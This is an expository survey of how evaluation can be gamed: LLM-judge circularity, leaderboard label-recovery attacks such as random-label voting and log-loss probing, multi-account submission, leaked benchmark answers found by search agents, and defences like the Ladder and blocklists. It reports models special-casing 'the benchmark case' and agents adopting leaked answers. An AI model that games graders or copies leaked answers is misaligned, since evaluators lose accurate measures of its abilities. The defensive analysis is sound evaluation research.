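Evaluation can also become circular when an entrant builds the grader, or something close to it, into its own system. Clarke and Dietz demonstrated this in 2025 by using UMBRELA both to reorder the results of systems from the 2024 RAG track and to grade them. The technique is useful, since human assessors also found the reordered lists better. But *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grader became much less reliable. For 60 systems, τ fell from 0.89 to 0.63, so the share of pairs of systems in the wrong order rose from about 6% to 19%. For the top ten, τ was 0.38, with about 31% of pairs in the wrong order. One system in the original competition already included a model that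 judged relevance. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) reports that it scored 0.81 from the automatic judge and 0.63 from people.

Dietz and colleagues then tested how much an entrant could gain by knowing more about the grader. They built a report-writing system called Crucible and scored it with an automatic judge on 19 report requests from TREC 2024, for which people had written all the nuggets. When Crucible used the judge's own prompt to discard badly supported sentences, its citation score rose by 18–20%. When it received the nuggets in advance, it covered 44–59% more of them. With both advantages it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures. The team compared only one pair of reports by eye and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, so the experiment does not establish how much of the gain came from better reports.

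Results from TREC 2025 suggest the same. In RAGTIME, filtering citations raised Crucible's support score from 0.83 to 0.99 under an automatic judge that used the same procedure as the filter. In the RAG track, where people judged the citations, variants of the system scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differed, so the scores are not directly comparable.

These findings weaken the protection that TREC gets from judging after entries are submitted. A human assessor's decisions do not exist before the deadline, but an entrant can produce a model's decisions at any time by running the same model. In the 2025 RAG track, GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it drafted the smaller questions for each topic, and people then reviewed them. An entrant with the same models and a similar prompt could have drafted a similar list in advance without seeing anything secret.

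Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping the judge's prompts and the nuggets hidden. TREC's AutoJudge track, new in 2026, also tests the judges blind. Teams submit a model's relevance labels for runs that no human has yet assessed, and the organisers compare them with the official human judgments once these are ready. The track could therefore show whether a judge still works on the newest systems. In its call for 2027, TREC no longer accepts correlation with past rankings as sufficient evidence for a new automatic measure.

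### What happens once the key is public

TREC publishes its judgments so that other researchers can use them. After that, they are an ordinary static answer key, which an agent with web access may find or a model may learn in training.

Sabir's 2005 run suggests how much such a key can raise a score. Sabir built the queries from the published judgments for the older collection and tuned their weights to do well on it. The queries reached a MAP of 0.90 on that collection but 0.27 on the new articles, where the topics were the same but there were no judgments to learn from. Sabir did this openly and within the rules, but anyone who had seen only the first score would have greatly overestimated the system.

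TREC-COVID, a series of five rounds in 2020, published its answer keys while the contest was still running. Each round kept the old topics, added new ones and used a larger collection of medical papers. Entrants could use the judgments from earlier rounds to learn what kind of paper was relevant, but they got no points for returning a known answer, because the organisers removed every document already judged for a topic before scoring the next round. This made the scores less stable, since each round relied only on its own new judgments.

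This works while new documents keep arriving and assessors are available to judge them. For a finished collection, a blind test needs new topics and new judgments. Rewording the old topics would not be enough, because an agent could recognise them and look up the documents.

### Which agent tasks suit late judging

This design suits long reports and open-ended research well. Nobody could list all the acceptable answers in advance, but a trained reader can recognise useful facts and check citations. Giving the same question to several different agents helps, because each may find evidence that the others miss. An evaluator with only one agent to test could add runs from older systems and human researchers to make the pool more varied.

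Judging answers after submission helps much less when the correct result is settled before the test starts. An agent can still copy the published fix for a known software bug, or a short factual answer that is already on the web. However, a person who reads the submitted code may notice grader gaming that an automatic test would miss.

Late judging is also too slow for developers who want a score within hours of each change to a model, since TREC's entrants wait at least a month. It requires assessors who can tell good work from bad. A NIST assessor can check whether a news article supports a sentence about athletes' pay, but checking a new mathematical proof would require a specialist or a proof-checking program.

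## Kaggle and evaluation servers: what a published score gives away

TREC's entrants wait at least a month for their scores. An evaluation server can return a score within seconds because its organisers already have the answer key when the contest opens. Entrants upload a prediction for each test item, and a program compares the predictions with the hidden labels. Each score reveals a little about the labels, and an entrant who submits often enough can work them out.

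### Splits and submission limits

Kaggle's main protection is that it decides the final ranking on the private split, whose scores entrants have not seen. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) describes how Kaggle shuffles the public and private items together before releasing them. Entrants submit predictions for all the items and should not know which split each belongs to.

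Servers also limit how often an entrant can submit. ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, allowed two submissions a week, and a Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening allowed five a day in 2017. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, also keeps its labels on a server and limits submissions. SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, withholds the test questions as well as the labels, and entrants submit their programs instead of predictions.

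The exact submission limit matters because an entrant who wants 700 scores needs 140 days at five a day, but nearly seven years at two a week. Some teams do submit about that many times. One made 671 submissions to the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle contest that ran for two years.

### Climbing the ranking with random guesses

Suppose every item has a yes/no label and the score is the share of correct labels on the public split. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that works without looking at the items. The entrant submits *k* sets of random labels. The sets each get about half of the public items right, with some scoring slightly higher or lower by chance. The entrant keeps the sets that scored at least half and submits their majority label for each item. A stronger variant also uses the sets that scored below half by reversing their labels, which would turn a score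 of 49% into 51%.

A short calculation gives the expected public score for the stronger variant:

1. Random labels on *n* public items produce a score with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Once the entrant has reversed the unlucky sets, the average score is √(2/π) standard deviations above one half, which is a lead of 1/√(2πn).
2. On any single item, each set is therefore right with probability 1/2 + 1/√(2πn). Over *k* sets, the correct label leads the wrong one by 2k/√(2πn) votes on average, and the standard deviation of that lead is about √k.
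3. The majority is right whenever the lead is positive. Dividing the average lead by its standard deviation gives √(2k/πn), so the expected accuracy is about Φ(√(2k/πn)). Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above the mean.

With 4,000 public items and 700 submissions, the correct label leads by about nine votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 26, which produces a public score of 63%. The simpler attack, which discards the unlucky sets, reaches about 59%. Both attacks score 50% on the private split, because the entrant has learned nothing about those labels.

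Blum and Hardt simulated the simpler attack with 4,000 public labels and 8,000 others. The public score improved steadily as the number of submissions grew, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near one half. The entrant does not need to know which items are public to carry out the attack.

Rounding the scores is a weak defence. The attack still works if each score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items. Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places, so an entrant could also change one prediction at a time and see whether the score moved. The score rises or falls if the item is public and stays the same if it is private. With 12,000 items, as in Blum and Hardt's simulation, about 12,000 submissions would reveal every label in the public split. Submission limits make this very slow when the score is a simple percentage, but other scoring rules can reveal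 several labels at once.

### Reading labels from a log-loss score

Many Kaggle contests score predicted probabilities by log loss. For each item, the server takes the natural logarithm of the probability the entrant gave to the correct class and reverses its sign. The score is the average over all items, and lower is better. An item adds nothing to the loss if the entrant gave the correct class a probability of 1, and adds a lot if that probability was tiny.

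Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, shows how to exploit this with two items and three classes, here called A, B and C. For the first item, the entrant submits the probabilities e⁻², e⁻¹ and whatever remains (about 0.135, 0.368 and 0.497). For the second, the entrant submits e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder (about 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.981). The first item then adds 2, 1 or about 0.70 to the total, depending on its correct class, and the second adds 8, 4 or about 0.02. The server reports the average of the two:

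| Correct class of first item | Second item is A | Second item is B | Second item is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

All nine scores differ, so a single submission reveals both labels. If the server returns 3.00, the first item is A and the second is B.

Whitehill used this method in the cervical cancer contest, which had three classes and 512 test images in its first stage. In most submissions, Whitehill probed six images, which have 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations of labels. For the remaining images, Whitehill entered either labels already recovered or a probability of one third for each class, so that their contribution to the score was known and could be subtracted. Seven images at a time were too many, because some of the 2,187 possible scores were too close together to tell apart.

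Whitehill recovered all 512 labels with fewer than 100 submissions, reaching a perfect loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848 without training a classifier. At five submissions a day, this takes about three weeks, so the daily limit did not prevent it.

In the second stage, Kaggle added new images, so the original 512 made up only about a quarter of the test set, though the public ranking still depended on them alone. Whitehill appeared to have a perfect score for about two weeks. The final ranking used the whole test set, and Whitehill, who had entered equal probabilities for every new image, fell to 225th place. The paper recommends ranking entrants only on items for which the server has never reported a score.

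### The Ladder

A private split protects the final ranking but leaves the public one open to attack. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm protects the public ranking by publishing fewer new scores. The server stores each entrant's best score and publishes a new one only if it beats that score by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point and an entrant's best error rate so far is 30%. If the next submission has an error rate of 29.5%, the server shows 30% again. If the one after that scores 28.4%, the server rounds to the nearest point and shows 28%. An entrant who submits random labels soon stops learning anything, because each lucky improvement makes the next one less likely. Among *k* random submissions, the number that beat the previous best grows only with the logarithm of *k*.

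The guarantee covers every strategy. For *k* submissions and *n* public items, the published best score stays within (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true one, up to a constant factor. On an ordinary server, the random-label attack produces an error that grows as √(k/n). The Ladder does better because an error rate can fall by a full margin only a limited number of times. With a one-point margin there can be at most about 100 improvements, so an entrant can see relatively few different histories of scores. The proof then treats all the submissions that could follow from these histories as if the entrant had chosen them in advance.

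Honest entrants lose little under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt applied a version that sets the margin automatically to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. A few neighbouring places in the top ten were swapped, but the differences were not statistically significant.

But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the guarantee would require a million items to reach an error of 0.01, and most contests have fewer. It also points out that an entrant can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission, since a new account has no previous best score to beat.

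Researchers later found ways to attack the Ladder from a single account. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack in which the entrant adds one variable at a time and notes which one caused each jump in the published score. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added random noise to the Ladder and lowered its guaranteed error from the order of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4, where n is the number of test items. In the paper's experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly stopped an attack that worked well against the original Ladder. For 4,000 items, that standard deviation is 4.7 percentage points, which would hide many of the small improvements that entrants want to measure.

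### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a related defence for researchers who repeatedly check results from their training data against a holdout set. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's accuracy on the two sets. If the difference is below a threshold, it returns the training accuracy, which the researcher already knows, so the researcher learns only that the two accuracies are close. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering altogether.

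Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items with coin-flip labels, which nobody can predict with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst chose 500 of 10,000 random variables because they correlated with the labels in both sets, and combined them into a classifier. On an ordinary holdout set, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate. With Thresholdout, the analyst did not overfit to the holdout set. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables carried information about the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

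Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, all its answers are accurate to within a chosen tolerance until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them expose overfitting. However, the constants in the proof are very large. Answering 1,000 questions to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, requires about 69 million holdout items. The experiment worked with far less data than the theorem covers because it used less noise than the proof requires. Thresholdout also fits contests like Kaggle's poorly, because the server would need each entrant's results on the training data too.

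### How many questions any defence can survive

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves a limit on all such defences. It considers a server with *n* items drawn from a larger population, which must answer questions about the whole population. The server can answer exponentially many questions by reporting averages over its items, provided the analyst fixes every question in advance. But when each question can depend on earlier answers, no computationally efficient method can stay accurate for more than about n³ questions. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

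In their proof, the attacker asks questions that gradually reveal which items the server holds. Once the attacker has identified almost all of them, the attacker can easily find a question on which those items are unrepresentative of the population. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n² questions, close to what the best efficient methods achieve. For 4,000 items, that is about 16 million questions, ignoring constant factors.

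The result describes a worst case in which the attacker knows the population from the start, which no real entrant does, and each item has many attributes. It also applies to servers that answer every question accurately. The Ladder avoids the limit by reporting only the best score so far, and Thresholdout avoids it by stopping once its budget runs out.

### Baidu's extra submissions

The best-known breach of a submission limit was by a team from the Chinese company Baidu. ImageNet (2015) announced that the team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit of two a week allowed about 48 submissions. The team made more than 40 of its submissions in five days in March. The organisers did not report any attempt to recover labels.

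The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other results and asked it to stay away from the server and the challenge for 12 months. The team apologised for the mistake. Baidu dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless".

The organisers thought that testing many similar models and choosing the best could give a small but potentially significant advantage. A rough calculation supports them. With ImageNet's 100,000 test images, an error rate near 5% has a sampling standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. If a team tested 200 independent models of equal quality, the top scorer would on average look about 0.19 points better than it was. The BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* reported error rates for Google and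 Microsoft that were only 0.14 points apart. Baidu's models were probably similar to one another, which would have made the advantage smaller.

### Little overfitting on Kaggle

Roelofs and colleagues looked for adaptive overfitting in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They assumed that entrants could fit their models to the public split but not the private one, so any overfitting would show up as a gap between the two scores.

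Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 contests scored by accuracy. If overfitting had been widespread, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off. They found that the two closely matched in 33 of the contests. The exception was a contest on robot surface detection, whose public and private items differed systematically.

The top 10% of submissions should show the most overfitting, since their teams had probably adapted most to the public split. This group's public scores were about one percentage point too high in a contest on predicting insurance purchases, but too low by about the same amount in a speech-recognition contest.

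The researchers also calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the ones they saw. In most of the contests they examined in detail, large gaps were more common than chance would predict. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submissions, a pattern that overfitting would produce. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the study, found strong evidence of overfitting but considered its extent mild.

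Most contests with large gaps had very small test sets or splits that were not random. One had 90 public items. In another, the test data were brain recordings from seven people, and the hosts put different people in the public and private splits. The study treats these contests as outliers, but another reviewer objected that splitting by person is realistic, because a working system must handle new people. In that reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is worst when the two sets of data are similar but not quite the same.

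### Why theory and practice differ

The theory describes what an entrant could do to a server, but most Kaggle entrants are trying to solve the problem and submit much less often than an attacker would. In the photo-quality contest, 200 teams made about nine submissions each. With 3,600 public items, nine submissions would raise the expected score of the random-label attack only from 50% to 51.6%. The private split also removes most of the reward for such an attack, because fitting the public split doesn't improve a team's final ranking.

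Blum and Hardt suggest another reason. Many researchers use a test set only to check whether their newest model is clearly better than their previous best. If they ignore small changes, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Roelofs and colleagues cite later theoretical work in which similarity between models and a larger number of classes also reduce overfitting. Similar models make many of the same mistakes, so testing another one is less likely to raise the best score by luck.

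These explanations depend on how people behave, and an agent may behave differently. It can submit thousands of times overnight if nothing stops it. With 5,000 submissions and 4,000 public items, the random-label attack reaches an expected public score of 81%, and an agent could implement it in a few lines of code.

### Agents that search against a score

Some agent tests encourage frequent submission. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how agents' results improve as they use more tokens, tells agents on a machine-learning benchmark to submit "early and often". After each submission, the program that produces the final grade returns the official score, which covers both visible and hidden datasets. This lets researchers measure progress over time, but the hidden datasets then work like a public split, and no private split remains to check the final result.

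In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) tested what happens when language models optimise against a score. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up programs for Apple graphics chips. In each round, a model revised the best program so far, and the test system ran the new version on a few settings, such as particular input sizes, and showed the model detailed results. If the new version scored higher, it replaced the previous best. At the end, Gallego ran the winning program once on a setting that the search had never used.

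In 53 cases the model had sped up the program by at least 5% on the settings it could measure. In 16 of them (30%), the improvement did not carry over to a new setting. Nobody had asked the models to exploit the test, but Opus 4.7 made one cryptographic program about eight times as fast by adding a special path for the value 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its notes. With the value 3, the program ran 10% slower than the original. Two other programs gave wrong results on the new setting. Gallego attributed two of the 16 failures to harmless causes, since the hardware left no room for improvement in those cases.

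The failure rate probably understates the problem, because three of the task descriptions accidentally named the final setting, and in four cases a model wrote a special code path for that setting and passed. When Gallego removed the names and repeated the searches, the special paths disappeared. However, 37 of the 53 improvements carried over, and some made programs many times faster even with a different kind of arithmetic.

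Gallego also proved that a search can inflate its score by up to the order of √(k/N) even if it learns only whether each new program is better than the last, where *k* is the number of such answers and *N* the number of test cases. Inflation from the random-label attack grows at the same rate. An evaluator who hides the score and reports only "better" or "not better" therefore still gives away information. The Ladder's margin helps because it makes most of the answers the same.

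*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) found no sign of overfitting in a different search, in which Claude Code repeatedly rewrote other agents and kept the best versions. Scores on held-out problems did not rise and then fall as the search went on. One of the held-out sets had 900 problems from the same benchmark, whereas Gallego's final test used a setting that differed from the ones in the search. Gallego's test was harder but closer to real use, because it also measured how well a program coped with a change in conditions. The evolution study's check is also fairly lenient, because held-out scores can keep rising while the scores used in the search rise faster and overstate the progress.

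Many agent benchmarks are small, which adds to the risk. On 60 tasks with a pass rate near 50%, chance gives a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. If a developer tested 27 independent variants of equal quality, the highest score would be about 13 points above their true pass rate. Meta privately tested that many variants of Llama 4 on another platform before one release.

Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even assuming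 no hidden selection.

A private split of the same size has the same sampling noise, but an agent cannot exploit that noise without seeing the scores. In the random-label attack, the expected private score stays at 50% whether the agent submits 700 times or 7 million. This protection lasts only until the private scores are published, and it does not help if the labels are available elsewhere. Kaggle publishes private scores when a contest ends, but a benchmark that reports one for every new model keeps running, and developers can use each published score to choose what to build next. Its organisers would need to replace the private items periodically and limit submissions by organisation, since Baidu got around a per-account limit by opening 30 accounts.

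## Finding the hidden answer somewhere else on the web

An evaluation server protects only the organisers' copy of the answer key. If entrants can read the questions and find the answers elsewhere, they can score well without learning anything from the server. Neither submission limits nor a private split prevents this, because an entrant who has found the labels needs to submit only once, and the outside source may cover the private split too.

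People exploited this weakness long before search agents did. In two Kaggle contests, the team that came first used answers the organisers had not given it.

### Two contests won with outside answers

The IJCNN Social Network Challenge ran on Kaggle from November 2010 to January 2011. Its 119 teams received a map of a social network, with about 1.1 million users and 7.2 million links between them. For the test, teams had to estimate how likely each of another 8,960 links was to be real. Half were real links that the organisers had removed from the map, and half were invented. The organisers had replaced the usernames with random numbers to prevent cheating, but during the contest entrants learned on its forum that the data came from Flickr, a photo-sharing website.

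Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011) used this in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*. They downloaded a larger part of the Flickr network and looked for the same people in both maps. They started with the most popular users, who were mostly the same in the two maps, and measured how much each pair's followers overlapped. The overlaps were similar in both maps, so the team could match ten users by eye. A program then worked outwards from these ten, matching a numbered user to a Flickr user if both had links to many of the same matched people.

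The program identified the users at both ends of 64.7% of the test links, and about 95% of these identifications were correct. The team could look up the answers for those links in its own copy of Flickr. For the rest, it trained a classifier, partly on the answers it had recovered. The combined entry scored 0.981 on a measure of the probability of ranking a real link above an invented one. The runners-up scored 0.969 by prediction alone, so the lookup gave the winners a lead of only 0.012. During the contest, Narayanan and colleagues told the organisers what they were doing and offered to withdraw, but the organisers accepted the method.

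The winners of a later contest hid where their answers came from. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, had asked Kaggle entrants to predict how quickly animals would find a home. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the winning team obtained the test answers, probably by scraping them from PetFinder.my or Kaggle. The team encoded the answers in its program and used them for one pet in ten, so that the result would not look too good. The decoding code had ordinary function names such as "get_dict".

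Benjamin Minixhofer, a teenager who had come sixth, discovered this nine months after the contest while helping PetFinder.my to install the winning programs. He calculated that without the answers the winning entry would have scored about 0.43 and come around 100th. (Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with so few stolen answers, since correcting a tenth of the predictions should remove only about a tenth of the errors.) In 2020 Kaggle disqualified the team, which had won $10,000, and permanently banned one of its members.

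Narayanan and colleagues had expected that a rule against outside data would not be enough. They considered the Netflix Prize's requirement that winning teams hand over their source code and explain their algorithms. An inspector would notice a program that only looked up answers, but if a team used the answers to tune a model with a huge number of parameters, the inspector would struggle to see where a small improvement had come from. Even in the PetFinder case, where the code contained the answers themselves, it took a volunteer to find them.

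### Search agents on ordinary benchmarks

Both teams set out to find the answers, but a search agent can also come across them by accident, because copies of popular benchmarks appear among ordinary search results. Han and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents in May and June 2025. They used Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, and a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions called GPQA. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a Hugging Face page whose address contained the benchmark's name.

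This happened for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA and 2–4% of GPQA, depending on the agent. In one case an agent worked out an answer to an HLE question, found a different answer in a copy of the benchmark and submitted that instead.

The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and gave the agents the contaminated questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. The questions were the same both times, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the fall. But even if the 15% means percentage points, a fall of that size on 3.4% of the questions would lower the overall HLE score by only half a point.

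Hugging Face was probably not the only source of answers. When the agents could search only pages dated before a benchmark's release, they scored lower on HLE and SimpleQA than with the open web, though still far higher than without search. So they had benefited from material published after the release. Some of that material may have been legitimate, and the date filter was imperfect because some pages carry no date. Scores on GPQA barely changed whichever sources the researchers blocked, which suggests that the models could answer most of its questions without searching.

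The 3% figure does not apply to search agents in general. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in these tests, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. Later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) collected 21,730 runs of agents on nine benchmarks and used language models to inspect the logs. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task.

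### Leaks in six medical benchmarks

Wang and colleagues searched for leaks beyond Hugging Face. They chose medical questions because revision sites, forums and question banks reproduce them widely. Most of their results come from Tongyi Deep Research, a publicly available agent from Alibaba that shows all its steps. They built a separate detector for each of their three grades of leak.

A program detects the mildest grade, in which search results point towards the benchmark, by comparing the results' addresses with a list of patterns. The list includes Hugging Face, GitHub, flashcard sites and the benchmarks' names. It also includes ordinary words such as "quiz" and "test", so an unrelated page about a blood test might match.

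The second detector checks how much of the question's wording a page repeats. It finds the longest unbroken stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's length. If a question has 200 characters and the page repeats 150 of them in a row, the result is 0.75.

For the worst grade, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro reads the question, the correct answer and the retrieved page. It reports a leak only if the page repeats long passages of the question word for word and pairs them with the correct answer. A similar case about a patient of a different age does not count, nor does a clinical guideline from which a reader could work out the answer.

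People checked only this third detector, and the paper gives no precision or recall for the other two. On the first 160 questions of one benchmark, Medbullets, every leak the third detector reported was real (100% precision), and it found 83.3% of the real leaks (its recall). That recall is based on at most a dozen leaks, because the detector reported only ten in the whole benchmark. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, its precision was about 95%, but nobody looked for leaks it had missed.

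The table shows how often Tongyi Deep Research retrieved an explicit answer and how well it scored. The last column covers only the questions where the researchers detected no leak of any grade.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer retrieved | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Accuracy with search, no leak detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 90.2% |
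| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 74.4% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| HLE-149 (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 20.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 37.6% |

MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, leaked by far the most. The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the dataset's questions and usually adopted them. Its answer was correct 19% of the time just before it opened a page with the answer, and 79% of the time one step later. The 19% figure is somewhat too low because the researchers counted a step as wrong if the agent had not yet stated an answer.

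They also fitted a survival model, a statistical method for studying how long it takes until an event happens, in this case the agent's first correct answer. On MedMCQA, an agent that had not yet reached the right answer was 2.3 times as likely to reach it at the next step if it had already seen a leaked answer. The ratio was above 2 on all six benchmarks, though the estimate for HLE-149 rests on only five leaks. Search results that only pointed to the benchmark gave no such advantage, and on five of the six benchmarks the agent was less likely to succeed after seeing them.

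### How much the leaks raised the scores

Wang and colleagues conclude that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%. This appears to be the gap on HLE-149 between the agent's accuracy on all the questions (24.8%) and on those with no detected leak (20.8%). But these are different sets of questions, so the researchers had to assume they were equally hard. In a controlled experiment, the agent would answer the same questions with and without access to the leaked pages.

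Unless the detector missed some leaks, the explicit answers cannot account for all four points. The agent retrieved answers to only three of the 149 questions, which raised its score by about two points at most.

On MedMCQA, by contrast, the agent did better on questions with no detected leak than on the benchmark as a whole. This is probably because hard questions take more searching, and a longer search turns up more pages connected with the benchmark. That explanation is more likely than the leaks having lowered the agent's score.

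The leaks added roughly one to five points to the agent's overall score on MedMCQA, depending on how it would have done without them. It got about 95% of the questions right when it had retrieved the answer. If it would otherwise have got 72% of those questions right, its average without search, the leaks added about five points. If it would have got 90% right, its average on questions with no detected leak, they added about one point.

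A high leak rate can also have little effect on the score when the agent can already answer most of the questions without searching. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so everything it found online, leaked or not, raised its score by only two points.

*Glasseek* reports a better-controlled comparison on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions for agents that browse the web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that people wrote these questions to have answers that are hard to find but short and easy to check. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose them.

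The *Glasseek* team ran five publicly available agents with and without protection against leaks. Without protection, each agent used a leak in between 2.1% and 11.2% of its runs. Blocking the sources lowered the agents' overall scores by between 0.1 and 5.1 points. Agents-A1 lost the most, dropping from 63.4% to 58.3% overall and from 91.6% to 46.5% on the questions where it had used a leak. That moved it below the team's own model, which scored 61.6%, so it would be useful for someone without a competing agent to repeat the test.

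Another agent, Apodex-mini, fell only from 81.0% to 76.2% on its leaked questions, so it would evidently have answered most of them correctly without the leaks. Counting leaks is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the questions.

Sometimes an evaluator cannot repeat a test or has no record of what the agent did. For such cases, *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) suggests describing the risk by checking whether the agent had a way to search, whether the prompt contained something it could look up, and whether there is positive evidence that nothing blocked the route to the answer. If all three are true, the agent had an opportunity to retrieve the answer, but this does not show that it did.

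### Correcting a score after the test

Claude Opus 4.6 found published answers to some BrowseComp questions, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes corrected scores. The correction lowered the model's best score from 83.97% to 83.73% as a single agent, and from 86.81% to 86.57% with several agents working together.

The two corrections are the same size, but Anthropic used different rules to reach them. For the single agent, an improved check found three more cases, and Anthropic marked all three wrong. For the group of agents, the check found eleven cases. Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions, and eight of the eleven answers were still correct. Marking all eleven wrong would have lowered the score to about 85.9%.

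Running the questions again gives a better estimate of what a model can do without the leaked pages. Marking the answers wrong takes less work, but it removes points that the model might have earned without those pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, uses the stricter rule of marking answers wrong for its single-agent result. Nine more cases lowered that score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

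### Blocked sites

Evaluators would rather prevent a leak than correct for it afterwards, and the simplest way to prevent one is to block the pages that contain the answers. Anthropic published the blocklist of 27 patterns it used when testing Opus 4.6 on HLE. The search tools reject any web address that contains one of these patterns. Some patterns cover whole sites, such as Hugging Face and the homework site Course Hero, and others cover a single page, including one post on X and one discussion on Hacker News.

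Someone had to find each of these pages before it could go on the list, and a new copy at another address would get past it. Anthropic therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read every transcript and flag possible leaks. People reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the company marked the confirmed cases as wrong. A later version of this check found three cases the first had missed, which lowered the HLE score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

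A broader blocklist catches more copies but also removes useful pages. *Glasseek* blocks GitHub repositories and Hugging Face dataset pages, and it filters out searches that name a benchmark. This would rarely hinder an agent answering medical questions, but an agent researching software may well need GitHub. Some evaluators avoid the live web and give every agent the same fixed set of saved pages.

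Blocking pages also doesn't remove answers that a model has memorised. *Glasseek* found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp's questions without searching, while a group of smaller open models averaged 1.5%. A model that already has a likely answer can use the web just to confirm it, which is much easier than finding it. Newer questions, such as those in LiveBrowseComp, are meant to reduce this advantage.

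### Marker strings, restricted files and encryption

Many benchmarks include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that marks a file as test data. AI developers can search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. An evaluator could also use it to filter the pages that an agent retrieves. Both uses fail if someone copies the benchmark without the string. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face with the string removed.

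Restricting access to the original file has a similar limit, because anyone who receives the file can upload it again without the restriction. HLE and GPQA both require users to request access on Hugging Face, but the leaks that Han and colleagues found came from re-uploaded copies. They asked for some of the HLE copies to be taken down or restricted, though this helps only with copies that somebody has noticed.

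Encryption hides a benchmark from search engines and from anyone who opens the file by accident. But its users need to decrypt it, and one of them may publish a readable copy. Han and colleagues also warn that more capable agents may be able to get past simple encryption and access restrictions. Encryption protects the benchmark better if the organisers keep the key private, but then outside researchers need their help to run it.

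### Withheld questions

Keeping the questions private protects better against copies, because nobody can post a question they have never seen. It works less well once an agent starts searching, because the agent may put parts of the question into its queries, which the search company then receives. If the evaluator later publishes the agent's logs, anyone can read the question there, perhaps with the answer.

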